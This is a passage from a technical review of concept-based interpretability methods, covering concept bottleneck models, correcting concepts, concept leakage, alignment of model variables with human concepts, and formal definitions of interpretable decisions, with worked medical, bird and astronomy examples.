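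The same caution applies to their medical case. They trained a network on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it, then looked in the network's representation for the five grades that doctors use to predict how likely the cancer is to spread. They could read each grade with 90% to 100% accuracy, and concluded that the network had discovered the grades. But doctors calculate the grade from two Gleason scores, which the network had received as inputs, so a network that only kept those scores would probably pass the same test.

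### Erasing and adding concepts

An analyst can test dependence more directly by changing a concept and running the model again. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) do this for sets of concepts, because erasing one at a time can mislead. Suppose a classifier labels a knee severe if it has narrowing and either bone spurs or sclerosis, and a patient's knee has all three. Erasing either the spurs or the sclerosis alone doesn't change the decision, because the other is still there. An analyst who erased concepts only one at a time would wrongly conclude that only narrowing matters.

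Canizales and colleagues look for two kinds of minimal concept set. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction when every other concept on the list is erased, but would not if any member were removed. The abductive explanations for this knee are {narrowing, spurs} and {narrowing, sclerosis}. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. The contrastive explanations for this knee are {narrowing} and {spurs, sclerosis}.

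In principle, showing that a set suffices means trying every combination of the other concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added concept. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original one, and they report evidence that this holds for their models. Under this assumption, the analyst can erase all the other concepts together and run the model only once.

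The method needs no labeled examples. It obtains each concept's direction by feeding captions that mention the concept to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A linear map then connects CLIP's representation to the classifier's. In tests of three classifiers on two image collections, a few short explanations covered a large majority of the images in each group examined. The concept "harbour" alone was enough to explain the decision for some photographs of ships, as was "forest" for some photographs of deer. Anyone can see from such explanations that the classifier may be relying heavily on the background.

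"Sufficient" has a weaker meaning here than a reader may assume, because erasing every other concept on the list leaves in place whatever the list doesn't cover. If the list has no term for a ship's hull, "harbour" may preserve the prediction only because information about the hull is still in the representation. Canizales and colleagues also acknowledge that erasing one concept can alter the strength of others.

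Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, change the image instead of the representation. They measure the probability of sufficiency, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. For knees that have no bone spur and that the classifier doesn't call severe, this is the chance that the classifier would have called such a knee severe if the knee had had a spur. If adding a spur would change the grade to severe for 60 of 200 such knees, the probability is 0.3.

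To compute this, the analyst needs a causal model of the concepts and a generator that turns a changed set of concepts into a new image. The causal model specifies what else should change when one concept changes. In photographs of faces, making a person older might also turn the hair grey. Bjøru and colleagues demonstrate the approach on classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of labeled face photographs. The approach needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the concept has a direction or a region inside the model. But a wrong causal model gives a wrong probability, and a generator that always drew a marker next to the spur would bring back TCAV's problem. If domain knowledge fits several causal models, the framework can report a range instead of a single probability.

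### Building the concepts into the model

Koh and colleagues write a concept bottleneck model as ŷ = f(g(x)), where g turns the X-ray x into one score per concept and f turns those scores into a grade ŷ. A developer can convert an ordinary network to this form by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and penalising wrong concept scores during training. This requires concept labels for the training images, but not for the images the model grades later.

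Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways and compared the results with a standard network. The knee task used 36,369 data points and ten clinical concepts. The bird task used 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 attributes, such as wing colour. For the knee task, they merged the two lowest grades to give a scale from 0 to 3, and the error below is the root mean square error on that scale.

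| Training | How f learns | Knee error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | from the true concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | from the scores of a finished g | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | together with g, minimising task error + λ × concept error | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

For knees, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. This is a favourable case, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. For birds, the best bottleneck model had an error rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, even though Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the noisy attribute labels by giving every bird of a species the attributes that most of its members had.

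The bottleneck helped when the background of the bird photographs became misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of scene for training and shuffled the scenes for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified between 48.2% and 49.6%. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds during training, and g is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

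### Correcting a concept

If the model reports a bone spur and the radiologist sees that it is an image artefact, she can set that score to zero and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

How well correction works depends on how the model was trained. The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any correction and better once all ten concepts were correct. To see why, suppose g's score is only half the true size of every spur, and severity equals the true size. If f learns from g's scores, it learns to double them. When the radiologist corrects a score of 1 to 2, f doubles that as well and returns 4. An f that learned from the true labels returns 2.

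In a joint model with λ = 0.01, which gave concept accuracy very little weight, entering the true concept values slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when f was a simple weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, although both were similarly accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. Good accuracy on grades and concepts therefore doesn't show that corrections will work, so a developer has to test them.

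A successful correction shows how the model's output depends on one of its own variables, but it doesn't show that the concept causes the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may predict arthritis well without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the patient's swelling wouldn't change the arthritis.

### When the vocabulary is too small

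A bottleneck gives the same prediction for any two inputs with the same concept scores. If 100 knees share the same scores and 70 of them are severe, no choice of f can be right about more than 70. A model can avoid this limit by encoding other information about the knee in small differences between scores, such as 0.83 and 0.84 for "bone spur". This is called concept leakage, and it makes the score a less reliable indicator of bone spurs.

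Adding concepts usually improves accuracy, but only if f can use them. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) varied the share of available concepts that models kept on two image collections. As the share grew, models with a flexible f became more accurate, while models whose f had to be a logical rule became less accurate.

Another remedy is a residual, a second path from the input to the output that bypasses the concepts, like the unnamed numbers in Irfan and colleagues' knee grader. The drawback, which Koh and colleagues had already noted, is that if the radiologist deletes a spur from the concept scores, the second path may still carry it. This weakness becomes obvious when half of the input is noise. Correct concepts from an expert should then fix the prediction, but the residual keeps supplying information from the damaged input. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* reports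 that recent work found significant degradation in such models.

One can test how much a model relies on its residual by entering wrong concepts on purpose. If the accuracy barely falls, the model made little use of the concepts. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) applied this test to models with residuals of up to 64 numbers, and also tested them with correct concepts and corrupted residuals. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) used wrong concepts to compare its own design with concept embedding models. Its design lost more accuracy, which is the better result in this test because it suggests that the model relies more on the concepts.

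Concept embedding models give each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score. The user still sees the name "bone spur", but the list can hold information beyond whether a spur is present. The extra numbers helped on a synthetic task about robots in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), where a concept embedding model was right in 86.4% of cases and an ordinary bottleneck model in 83.9%. But they were a disadvantage after every concept was perfectly corrected, when the embedding model was right in 95.9% of cases and the ordinary one in 97.3%.

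Developers can also add concepts without paying for labels. In the best-known method, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes it, a language model proposes concepts, a filter removes some of them, and CLIP scores how well each image matches each remaining concept. The bottleneck then learns to reproduce those scores. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports accuracy gains of 1.0% to 7.4% over earlier bottleneck models on eleven datasets, with significantly fewer concepts.

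These models are harder to correct. A radiologist can say that a spur is absent, but the model has no yes-or-no value to change, so someone has to decide which number on CLIP's scale means "absent". In the robot benchmark, every type of model was less accurate after complete correction with discovered concepts than with the true ones.

### A comparison on variable stars

*Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (Yin, 2026) compares three families of classifier on stars whose brightness changes, using data from the Gaia space telescope. The concepts are 12 quantities that astronomers already use, including the period of the changes, the star's colour, and ratios such as R31 that describe the shape of the light curve (a plot of brightness over time). One of the 12 was missing for every star, so only 11 carried information.

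| Family | What it receives | Where the concepts come from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based (random forest) | the 12 quantities | they are the inputs | 99.8% |
| Concept-constrained | the 12 quantities | they are the inputs | 94.4% |
| Full concept bottleneck | light curve, period, colour and mean brightness | the model predicts them | 92.9% |

The first two results come from cross-validation on 15,300 stars in six classes, and the third from a set of 2,500. Yin attributes the 5.4-point gap between the first two families to the bottleneck, and describes it as a tradeoff for the guarantee that the model depends only on named concepts.

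This is hard to accept because the random forest receives only the same 12 quantities, so it has the same guarantee. Yin objects that a forest can combine them through unnamed interactions, but so can the concept-constrained model, which passes them through two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. An ordinary neural network on the same inputs reached 95.8%, only 1.4 points more than the constrained one. Another version, which expanded each concept separately into four numbers, reached 99.1%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how well a small neural network learned from this table, rather than from the use of named concepts.

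The ability to correct errors doesn't distinguish the two families either. When Yin added noise to all the quantities, the forest's accuracy fell to 30.6% and the constrained model's to 62.6%, so the constrained model was clearly more robust. An astronomer could repair both models' errors by entering the right values, though Yin says that only the constrained model's are repairable.

The full bottleneck model is a stronger test because it has to infer the concepts itself. Yin again added noise to its concept scores, which reduced its accuracy from 92.9% to 52.7%. Replacing every score with its true value raised accuracy only to 68.5%. This recovered about 39% of the lost accuracy, since (68.5 − 52.7) / (92.9 − 52.7) ≈ 0.39. Yin reports the recovery as 73.7%, but that is the ratio of 68.5 to 92.9.

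An astronomer who corrected every concept would therefore make this model 24 points less accurate. Yin attributes the drop to f having adapted to the encoder's own version of the concepts, as in the example of the halved bone spurs. Some of those versions were far from the originals. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, the encoder scored 0.37 on R31 and 0.04 on another shape measure. It scored highest on colour (0.97), mean brightness (0.94) and period (0.83), but it had received all three as inputs.

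The study also shows that a concept can keep its name while its meaning changes. When Yin applied the concept-constrained model to stars from another survey, OGLE-IV, its accuracy fell to 17.5%, about the level of guessing, while the forest's was 43.8%. After further training on the new data, the constrained model reached 53.3% and the forest 96.3%. A comparison of each concept across the surveys showed that the measure of how reliable a period is had shifted most. The two data pipelines had used the same name for different formulas. An astronomer who knows both formulas can understand this diagnosis at once, although she could have made the same comparison on the forest's inputs.

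### Where concept bottlenecks stand

Research on these models has grown quickly. The survey *What's in the Bottle* (2026) covers 2 papers from 2020, 11 from 2023 and 50 from 2025. It identifies defining, obtaining or learning the concepts as the main difficulty.

Much of the recent work tries to make corrections more effective. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises excess information in the concept scores, and its models became steadily more accurate as the researchers corrected each group of concepts. Models restricted to yes-or-no concepts also reached high accuracy after many corrections, but they started far lower and gained little from the first few, which are probably all that a busy radiologist would make. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests corrections in models with a residual, on datasets with some concepts missing.

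Poor image quality can also change the reasons a model gives. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) measured how far each concept's score moved, on average, under ten types of image corruption at five levels of severity. Some concepts were much more stable than others. Keeping the stable ones worked better than keeping a random set of the same size, for all three models and both datasets. A developer could use such a measurement to decide which concepts to show a user when an image is blurred.

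Most experiments assume that whoever corrects a concept is always right. *Measuring What Matters* relaxed this assumption in its robot task. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised the ordinary bottleneck model's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2% with perfect corrections, 89.8% with an expert's, and 84.7% with a language model's. With all concepts open to correction, accuracy was 97.3%, 90.6% and 87.5%, respectively.

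In the same benchmark, one design barely responded even to correct information. It replaces a corrected concept with a learned code for "present" or "absent", and it learns these codes by matching them to its own concept detector. Two of the three concepts that mattered were hard to see in the images, and the detector did no better than chance on them. Their codes for "present" and "absent" ended up nearly identical, so a user's corrections hardly changed what the final predictor received for the concepts where they were most needed.

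## Whether a named concept keeps its meaning inside the model

Concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about something other than the concept, can mislead a user even when the score is accurate. Suppose a model gives every triangle a "triangle" score of 0.99 if it is on the left of the picture and 0.97 if it is on the right, and a later layer uses the difference. A user who reads "positive, because it is a triangle" can't tell that the triangle's position determined the classification. Two groups demonstrated the problem in 2021.

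### Odd and even digits

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The pictures were half odd and half even and included no 4s or 5s, so the true answer for both concepts was always no, and a classifier given only the true answers could do no better than guess. They first trained the model to score the concepts, without reference to the odd–even task. A network that received only the two scores still classified 69% of new pictures correctly.

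The reason is that a score between 0 and 1 reflects how far a picture lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits. A 9 may get a slightly higher "is a 4" score than a 0, because it looks more like a 4. The scores therefore preserve much of how the pictures differ. The pictures' first principal component, a single number that summarises the largest differences among them, was enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. Both concept scores correlated strongly with it (−0.72 and −0.67).

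A concept-based model can be accurate even if its concepts have no sensible connection with the task. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and treated each one as a concept that was "true" for all the pictures on one side. With 100 of these concepts, a classifier reached 78% accuracy on the odd–even task from the true yes-or-no labels and 92% from the continuous scores.

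Another of their experiments left out a necessary concept. The data contained three independent yes-or-no facts, and the label was positive when at least two were true. Someone who knows only the first two facts can be sure of the label when they agree but must guess when they differ, so she is right 75% of the time. A bottleneck model with concept labels for only those two facts was right more than 90% of the time. Each of its two scores also predicted the third fact, at about 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A spare unit added for the missing fact did not reliably encode it, and the two named scores still predicted it at almost 0.7.

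### One knee sign in place of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues retrained the knee-grading models of Koh and colleagues with one concept at a time in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). A single sign shouldn't be enough to grade a knee well, and it isn't when the true labels are used.

| How the grade is computed | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
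| From the true concept labels | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With its best single concept, the jointly trained model was almost as accurate as with all ten, so the score named after that one sign must have contained much of the information about the grade itself. Models trained in the other two ways had accuracy close to what the true concept labels allow, so here, unlike in the digit experiment, training the concepts separately prevented most of the leakage. The amount of leakage seems to depend on details unrelated to the concepts. In an artificial task where the true concept labels allowed 74.5% accuracy, Mahinpei and colleagues reached 95.9% with one kind of output unit for the concept scores and 89.5% with another.

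Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps to see which parts of a photograph affected each bird attribute. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. These maps are weaker evidence of a fault in the models. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to the purpose, and *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points to the labels as a cause, which Koh and colleagues had made the same for every bird of a species. When the legs are hidden, a model can match the "leg colour" label only by recognising the species from something else. The score may then reflect the usual leg colour of the species, whereas a birdwatcher would take it to describe the bird in the photograph.

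### Finding the position from shape and size

The clearest demonstration uses dSprites, a collection of small computer-generated pictures. Each shows one white object on a black background, and the object's shape, size, rotation and position are known exactly. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) trained models on pictures in which the object was always near the centre, with complete labels for shape, size and rotation. They then moved the objects around and set a task that depends only on position: deciding whether an object lay within a fixed distance of one corner.

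Correct values for shape, size and rotation don't help with this task. Yet a simple classifier given only a bottleneck model's concept scores was right about 90% of the time. This is 80% leakage, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect accuracy.

Marconato and colleagues explain this as a failure on unfamiliar inputs. The shapes' position hardly varied during training, so the model didn't learn to ignore it. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because all the labeled shapes are in the centre.

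Their own design, the GlanceNet, compresses each picture into named and unnamed variables and learns to rebuild the picture from both. Its classifier receives only the named variables. Training matches these to concept labels and encourages the variables to vary separately. In use, the model also rejects any picture that it can't rebuild well or whose scores are far from those of every training class.

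GlanceNets showed negligible leakage in the position test, but without the rejection step leakage was 98%, higher than the ordinary bottleneck model's. In a version of the digit experiment, leakage was about 28% for the bottleneck model, 2% for a GlanceNet and 30% for a GlanceNet without rejection. The full GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the digits, and the researchers counted each rejection as a random guess. The scores evidently still contain the extra information, and rejection prevents leakage by keeping those scores from being used. This is a sensible precaution, since a radiologist is better off with no reason than with a false one, but it doesn't make the "size" score represent size when the shape is off-centre.

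### Equal accuracy and unequal leakage

A developer can't detect leakage by checking how often a model predicts the concepts correctly. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models that both predicted every concept and every label correctly on pictures of coloured solids. The models differed only in how much weight their training gave to the concept labels. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model lost no accuracy. The other model's accuracy was 67 percentage points below that of a final layer trained on the true values, because its own final layer had learned to rely on information in the scores that the true values didn't contain.

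Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage and propose a measure for each. A "bone spur" score may contain more information about the final grade, or about another concept such as narrowing, than the presence of a spur would justify. Leakage about the grade was usually the better predictor of trouble when someone corrected the concepts. They trace leakage to too little weight on the concept labels, scores that can express more than the labels do, missing concepts, and a final layer that can't represent the true relation between concepts and label. Giving the concept labels more weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

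Their medical example is a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts that pathologists read from a biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts describes. During training, the model may then learn to encode an estimate of the spread in its "tumour grade" score. A doctor who corrects the grade would also alter that estimate without knowing it was there.

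### Transferring names by turning knobs

These experiments show that a concept's name can be wrong, but they don't establish what would make it right. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues proposed an answer that distinguishes the factors in the world that produce a picture, the variables the machine computes from it, and the concepts a person applies to it. Names belong to the person's concepts, and the problem is to transfer them to the machine's variables without changing their meaning.

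Suppose the user has a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the machine's variables. When she turns the "size" knob, the shape in the picture grows. If one of the variables on the display changes, she labels it "size". She then does the same with the other knobs. The names are good if she can then predict how the display will change whenever she turns a knob.

Marconato and colleagues call the machine's variables aligned with the concepts if two conditions hold:

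1. Each named variable responds to one concept only. As long as that concept stays fixed, the variable stays the same, whatever else changes in the picture.
2. The response is monotonic. As the concept increases, the variable always moves in the same direction, on average over any random noise.

In symbols, each named variable has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gᵢ, Nⱼ)

where Gᵢ is the single concept that belongs to variable j, Nⱼ is independent noise, and μⱼ is a function that on average only rises or only falls as Gᵢ increases. Two variables may share a concept, as when a machine records size in both centimetres and inches, because the user can trace both back to size.

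### How each condition can fail

Let size run from 1 to 5 and position from 0 (far left) to 4 (far right), and suppose the machine computes

M = size + 0.5 × position

A user who turns only the size knob sees M rise by 1 at each step and labels M "size". But M also responds to position, so the first condition fails. M is 4 for a shape of size 4 at position 0, size 3 at position 2, or size 2 at position 4. If an explanation cites a "size" of 4, she can't tell which of these shapes is in the picture.

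If every training and test picture had the shape at position 0, M would equal the size exactly and this variable would look faultless. It also leaks information about position, because among shapes of size 3 a classifier can recover the position exactly as 2 × (M − 3).

Now suppose that the machine computes

M = |size − 3|

This variable depends only on size, so it meets the first condition. As the user turns the size knob from 1 to 5, the display shows 2, 1, 0, 1, 2. If she tries only the settings from 3 upwards, she will write "size" under it and conclude that 2 means large, but the smallest shape also gives 2. The second condition excludes this variable because it falls and then rises as size increases.

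The second example shows that the first condition, which researchers call disentanglement, is not enough to make a representation interpretable, although many have treated it as the mark of one that is. Requiring a different reading for every size would not help either. A machine that showed 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3 for sizes 1 to 5 would lose no information, but the user would need a table to read it and could not guess the readings for sizes in between.

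### Why aligned variables don't leak

When a label depends only on position, as in the dSprites test, Marconato and colleagues define leakage as how much better the best possible classifier predicts the label with the named scores than the best one does without them. They measure it with position set independently of everything else. Otherwise, if large shapes happened to be mostly on the left, a score that measured only size would help predict position without any leakage.

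If the scores are aligned with shape and size, moving a shape doesn't change them. They therefore have the same distribution for positive and negative pictures, so the classifier can't use them to tell the two apart, and leakage is zero. But zero leakage doesn't imply alignment. For example, the variable |size − 3| contains no information about position, but it isn't aligned with size.

The proof covers only inputs for which the variables are aligned. A model could meet both conditions for shapes in the centre but neither for shapes at the edge. The GlanceNet without its rejection step may be an example.

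Other researchers attribute leakage to the continuous scores. Havasi and colleagues argued that it can occur when a continuous number stands for a yes-or-no concept, and gave the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only "tail" and "fur", which both animals have. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) supported this view with two artificial datasets whose concepts had nothing to do with the task. Accuracy should have been near 50%, and rounding the scores to yes or no brought it down to about that level. Marconato and colleagues reply that the cause is a lack of alignment, since a continuous "fur" score that responded only to fur would not separate cats from dogs.

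The two explanations are compatible. A continuous score can carry extra information, and in a misaligned model it does. Rounding the score removes most of that information, but also removes any indication of how sure the model is. Some extra information can also remain after rounding. If a model wrongly answers "no triangle" mainly for triangles on the right, even its rounded answers are correlated with position.

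### Concepts that depend on one another

Naming a model's variables is simplest when the concepts can change independently, but many human concepts are connected. Heating a piece of metal makes it glow, so a change in temperature also changes its colour. Someone who knows this would not accept the name "temperature" for a variable if raising it left the model's colour variable unchanged.

Marconato and colleagues handle such cases without changing the basic idea. Suppose M₁ and M₃ record a piece of metal's temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and M₂ records its colour. Heating the metal changes all three, while painting it changes only M₂. Heating it while holding its colour fixed changes M₁ and M₃ but not M₂. M₂ therefore responds to temperature only through colour, which is how the concepts themselves are related.

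This works when the user changes something in the world and reads the model's variables, but it can fail when she edits those variables directly. If the model has no link from M₁ to M₂, raising M₁ leaves M₂ at the colour of cold metal, even though both variables have the right names. Marconato and colleagues therefore add a stricter requirement that a change to a machine variable must have the same effects inside the model as the matching change has among the user's concepts. This is relevant to concept bottleneck models because their users correct the model's concept scores directly.

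Sometimes a machine divides up a group of related concepts differently from the user. She may describe a shape's position by horizontal and vertical coordinates, while the machine uses distance and angle from the centre. The machine's two variables then match her two concepts only as a pair. Marconato and colleagues allow concepts to mix within such a group, which they call a block, but not between blocks. In place of monotonicity, they require that the user can anticipate how the block will change and that the concepts can be recovered from it. A block that combined the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would probably fail, because she would struggle to predict how it changes. They leave it to user studies to establish which combinations people can follow.

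### Knobs that no one can turn

A programmer can enlarge a shape in dSprites without moving it and see which of the model's variables change, but no one can add a bone spur to a patient's knee to do the same. In practice, as Marconato and colleagues acknowledge, people transfer concept names to variables by collecting or constructing labeled examples and looking for variables that match the labels. This test is weaker when concepts occur together, as "orange" and "basketball" did in Freiesleben's example.

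Marconato and colleagues accept that labels from general sources can't guarantee alignment with a particular user. They criticise their own earlier design, GlanceNets, because it was meant to align the model with the factors that generate the pictures instead of with anyone's concepts. They suggest training on general labels first and then adjusting the model with a small number of the user's own labels. They describe estimating alignment without a full set of labels as an open question.

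Alignment would at least reduce the number of examples needed to check names. In an idealised case with yes-or-no concepts that vary freely, Marconato and colleagues calculate that matching a misaligned representation to the user's concepts could take up to 2 to the power of *n* examples, where *n* is the number of concepts. If the representation is aligned, changing each of its components once is enough. For ten concepts, that means about ten examples instead of up to 1,024.

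### Too strict and too weak

Monotonicity only makes sense for concepts whose values have an order, and the dSprites shapes (squares, ellipses and hearts) have none. To handle such concepts, developers can give each shape its own yes-or-no variable, and the version of alignment for blocks covers these groups of variables.

The condition allows some good concepts that it seems to exclude, provided that the user's vocabulary includes them. For example, a variable that computes the distance of a patient's temperature from 37 degrees is not monotonic in temperature, so it is misaligned with "temperature". But it is aligned with "abnormal temperature", which any doctor understands, so the mistake would be labelling it "temperature".

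The more worrying problem is that the condition permits so much. A narrowing score that rises steadily as the joint space closes is monotonic and so meets the condition, even if the software prints "narrow" for every gap under 6 millimetres. Alignment in this sense preserves the order of cases but does not fix the threshold at which a word starts to apply, and radiologists and fuzzy classifiers tend to differ on that threshold.

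For yes-or-no concepts, monotonicity requires only that the average score differ between the two cases. A "bone spur" score that averaged 0.51 with a spur and 0.49 without one, and otherwise varied at random, would meet both conditions but be nearly useless. Marconato and colleagues note that one can tighten the second condition to suit the application. A radiologist would need a much tighter condition and a separate check that the score is accurate.

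### Leakage that may do no harm

Marconato and colleagues accept imperfect alignment. People communicate well enough without agreeing exactly on what words mean, so small differences are unlikely to matter. Concepts that never appear in an explanation don't need to be aligned. For example, a model that judges whether apples are ripe needs a reliable "red", but it doesn't matter how it represents blue.

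Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, goes further and argues that some leakage is desirable, because a model limited to an incomplete list of concepts can't be accurate. The paper calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

where I(Y; R | C) is how much R tells about the label Y to someone who already knows the concepts C. R is the part of the representation that a correction leaves alone, and X is the input. R must therefore hold nearly everything about the label that the input contains and the concepts don't. The second condition, localization, requires that whatever a concept contributes to predicting the label be in the part of the representation that a correction replaces.

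Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had 22 named scores and 500 unnamed units, and was trained with an extra penalty for errors made when all the concepts were correct. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck model that allowed no leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting those predictions helped the leaky model more.

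To find out whether the leaky model used the concepts in the same way as the leak-free one, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, compared with 2.01 without the extra penalty. Two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45.

This is good evidence that the penalty keeps the named concepts in use, but it doesn't show that they explain most of a decision. Five hundred small weights can together affect a decision more than five large ones, and the size of a weight depends on the scale of the unit it multiplies. The extra 26 points of accuracy came from information outside the list of concepts.

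Part of the disagreement is about what "leakage" means. Espinosa Zarlenga counts a residual as leakage, but a model can have these unnamed units and still have a "black wing" score that tracks only black wings. An explanation that cites that score is true but incomplete. If the "tumour grade" score also contains a hidden estimate of the cancer's spread, an explanation that cites it is false. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that a partial explanation is still useful is persuasive in the bird example, but it doesn't help a doctor who corrects the tumour grade.

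Even leakage that meets the two conditions can interfere with corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that the conditions don't guarantee that corrections help, since this also depends on the final part of the model. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

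They were mainly concerned about users who correct only some of the concepts. Suppose severity is the sum of a spur score and a narrowing score, both of which should be 2, and the model predicts 3 and 1. The total is right because the errors cancel. If a radiologist corrects only the spur score, the total falls from 4 to 3, and it returns to 4 only when she also corrects the narrowing score.

Verghese and colleagues looked for this effect in bird models that each had 50 named concepts and a residual. They corrected the concepts one after another in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 helped on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model's average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. A second penalty, for any single correction that makes the prediction worse, reduced this share to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%.

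The average increases, measured in the loss that the models minimise in training, were small: 0.0054 at the worst point and 0.0004 with the second penalty. These averages cover many birds, so they could hide cases in which a true correction turned a right answer into a wrong one. The harm tended to be greater when the listed concepts left more of the task unexplained.

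## Formal definitions of an interpretable decision

A radiologist may know what every named score in a knee model means and still not know how the model turns those scores into a grade. A definition of an interpretable decision has to cover that step too. In 2025, Barbiero and colleagues proposed one called inference equivariance, which compares the model's inference with the user's. Two 2026 papers, by largely the same group, changed what the definition requires of the words and of the reasoning.

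### Two routes to one conclusion

In the 2025 example, a model receives two numbers about a picture of a digit and returns a third:

| Picture | X₁ | X₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A zero that isn't red | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A one that isn't red | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who studies the table might read X₁ as "is a one", X₂ as "is red" and the output as "is even". She can then reach a conclusion about the second picture in two ways. She can run the model, get 1 and translate this as "even". Or she can first translate the inputs into "not a one, not red" and work out for herself that the digit is even. (This inference is safe only because the table contains nothing but zeros and ones.)

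```
model's inputs  ---- model's inference m ---->  model's output
      |                                               |
 translation τ                                   translation τ
      |                                               |
      v                                               v
user's terms    ---- user's inference h ----->  user's conclusion
```

The model is interpretable to her if both routes lead to the same conclusion for every input x:

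τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

If the routes agree for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable to her. Explaining a network through a simpler model, such as a decision tree fitted to its outputs, requires checking two translations, one between the network and the tree and another between the tree and the user.

### Why concepts shorten the check

Checking the two routes on a sample of pictures doesn't show that they agree on the rest. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible pictures of 10 by 10 black or white pixels. That is too many to check, since it would take about 40 trillion years at a billion pictures per second. The number of pictures is still far smaller than the usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, although Barbiero and colleagues write that it is larger.

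Their solution is to check the step from concepts to output instead. This requires a small set of concepts C that holds everything in the input X that is relevant to the output Y:

I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X) and I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0 for every input element Xⱼ

Under the first condition, the concepts carry about as much information about the output as the whole input does. Under the second, the pixels add no further information about the output once the concepts are known. With ten yes-or-no knee signs, there are only 1,024 combinations to check, and each check covers every X-ray that shows that combination.

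The translation must also be sound, meaning that a word and its translation apply to the same objects. For example, "red" can be soundly translated into the Latin *rubrum* but not into *unum* ("one"). The underlying notion of a concept comes from formal concept analysis.

Barbiero and colleagues then prove a theorem on bounded verification. For an input with D elements, someone can check inference equivariance in fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if such a set of K concepts exists, K is smaller than D, and the translation is sound for every concept and for the output. To show that these conditions are sufficient, they count the 2ᴷ combinations of K yes-or-no concepts. To show that the conditions are necessary, they argue that the table would otherwise be at least as large as before.

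The bound is easy to satisfy, since reducing 100 pixels to 99 concepts is enough. The "only if" part also assumes that the checker must go through a table row by row. But someone who knows that the model and the user's rule are both weighted sums of 100 pixels can use 101 well-chosen pictures, and no concepts, to confirm that the two agree everywhere.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes a sound translation. To establish that the model's "bone spur" applies to the same X-rays as the radiologist's, someone would have to compare the two on every possible X-ray, and there are as many of those as before. In practice, as the 2025 paper acknowledges, developers train the model's concept scores to match labels on a sample. Concepts therefore make the reasoning easy to check, but the meaning of the words still has to be estimated from examples.

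### If any translation is allowed
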